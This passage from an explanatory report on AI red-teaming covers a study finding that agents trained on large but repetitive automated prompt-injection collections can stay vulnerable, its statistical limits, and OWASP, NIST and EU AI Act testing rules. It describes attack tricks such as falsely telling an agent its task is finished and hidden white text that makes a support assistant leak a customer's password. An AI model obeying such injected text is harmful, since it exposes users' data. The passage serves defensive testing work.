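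The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. The most successful method against each copy worked on 47.5 percent of the test tasks for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5 percent for the other. They repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, making four comparisons in all. In three of them, the agent trained on the larger collection was more vulnerable.

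They attribute this to the attack tools repeatedly reusing whatever works. If an attack succeeds by claiming that the agent's task is already finished, for example, the tool may generate thousands of rewordings of that claim. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these mainly reward different wording. An agent trained on the results may resist a few tricks very well but remain vulnerable to others.

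The evidence for the headline result is limited. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the test had only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The rates of 47.5 and 27.5 percent represent 19 and 11 tasks, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. In the other three comparisons, the two agents differed by only one or two tasks. The study also compares two trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that training made either one worse than it was before.

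A further experiment supports the explanation better. It used a third attack tool, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. Agents trained on this tool's attacks had the lowest attack success rates in all four comparisons, from 2.5 to 20 percent. The tool's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm if the attacks are varied. The three collections differed in other ways too, and the researchers don't claim variety explains the whole effect. An LLM scored how well each collection covered new techniques, and nobody has checked its scores against human judgement.

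Near-duplicate attacks can mislead even a team that never trains a model. Suppose a regression suite has 1,000 saved attacks, of which 900 are rewordings of one trick and the other 100 use nine different tricks. Each attack works 10 percent of the time. The team then adds a filter that stops only the common trick. The suite's success rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, although nine of the ten tricks work as well as before. Calculating a rate for each trick and averaging the ten would show a drop from 10 to only 9 percent.

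The team should therefore group its attacks by technique, limit the size of each group, and report how many techniques succeeded at least once. Reworded attacks can still show whether a fix works against the technique or only against the original text.

### What guidance and law ask for

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides red-teaming into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation. It emphasizes reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. OWASP's general advice on AI security testing is to test regularly, at least before deployment, and to keep revising the set of attacks. Both documents are voluntary.

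NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Measure function calls for evaluating and documenting a system's security and monitoring its behaviour in production. A 2024 companion document on generative AI recommends red teaming for attacks such as prompt injection. Neither document sets a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate, so a company can follow both and still try each attack only once.

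The EU AI Act legally requires adversarial testing, but only by developers of the most powerful models. Under Article 55, they must conduct and document these tests to find and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to areas such as public health or security. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

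A company doesn't take on this duty just by building a support assistant on such a model. The model's developer has to test for systemic risks, but may never test whether white text in a ticket can make the assistant reveal a password from one customer's database. The company may still be liable for a leak under other laws, such as those on data protection.

The Act requires testing to reflect the state of the art but doesn't specify how often to repeat it. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, calls for lighter evaluations at set trigger points, which can depend on the date, the stage of development or a change in who has access to the model. Developers largely choose the trigger points themselves.
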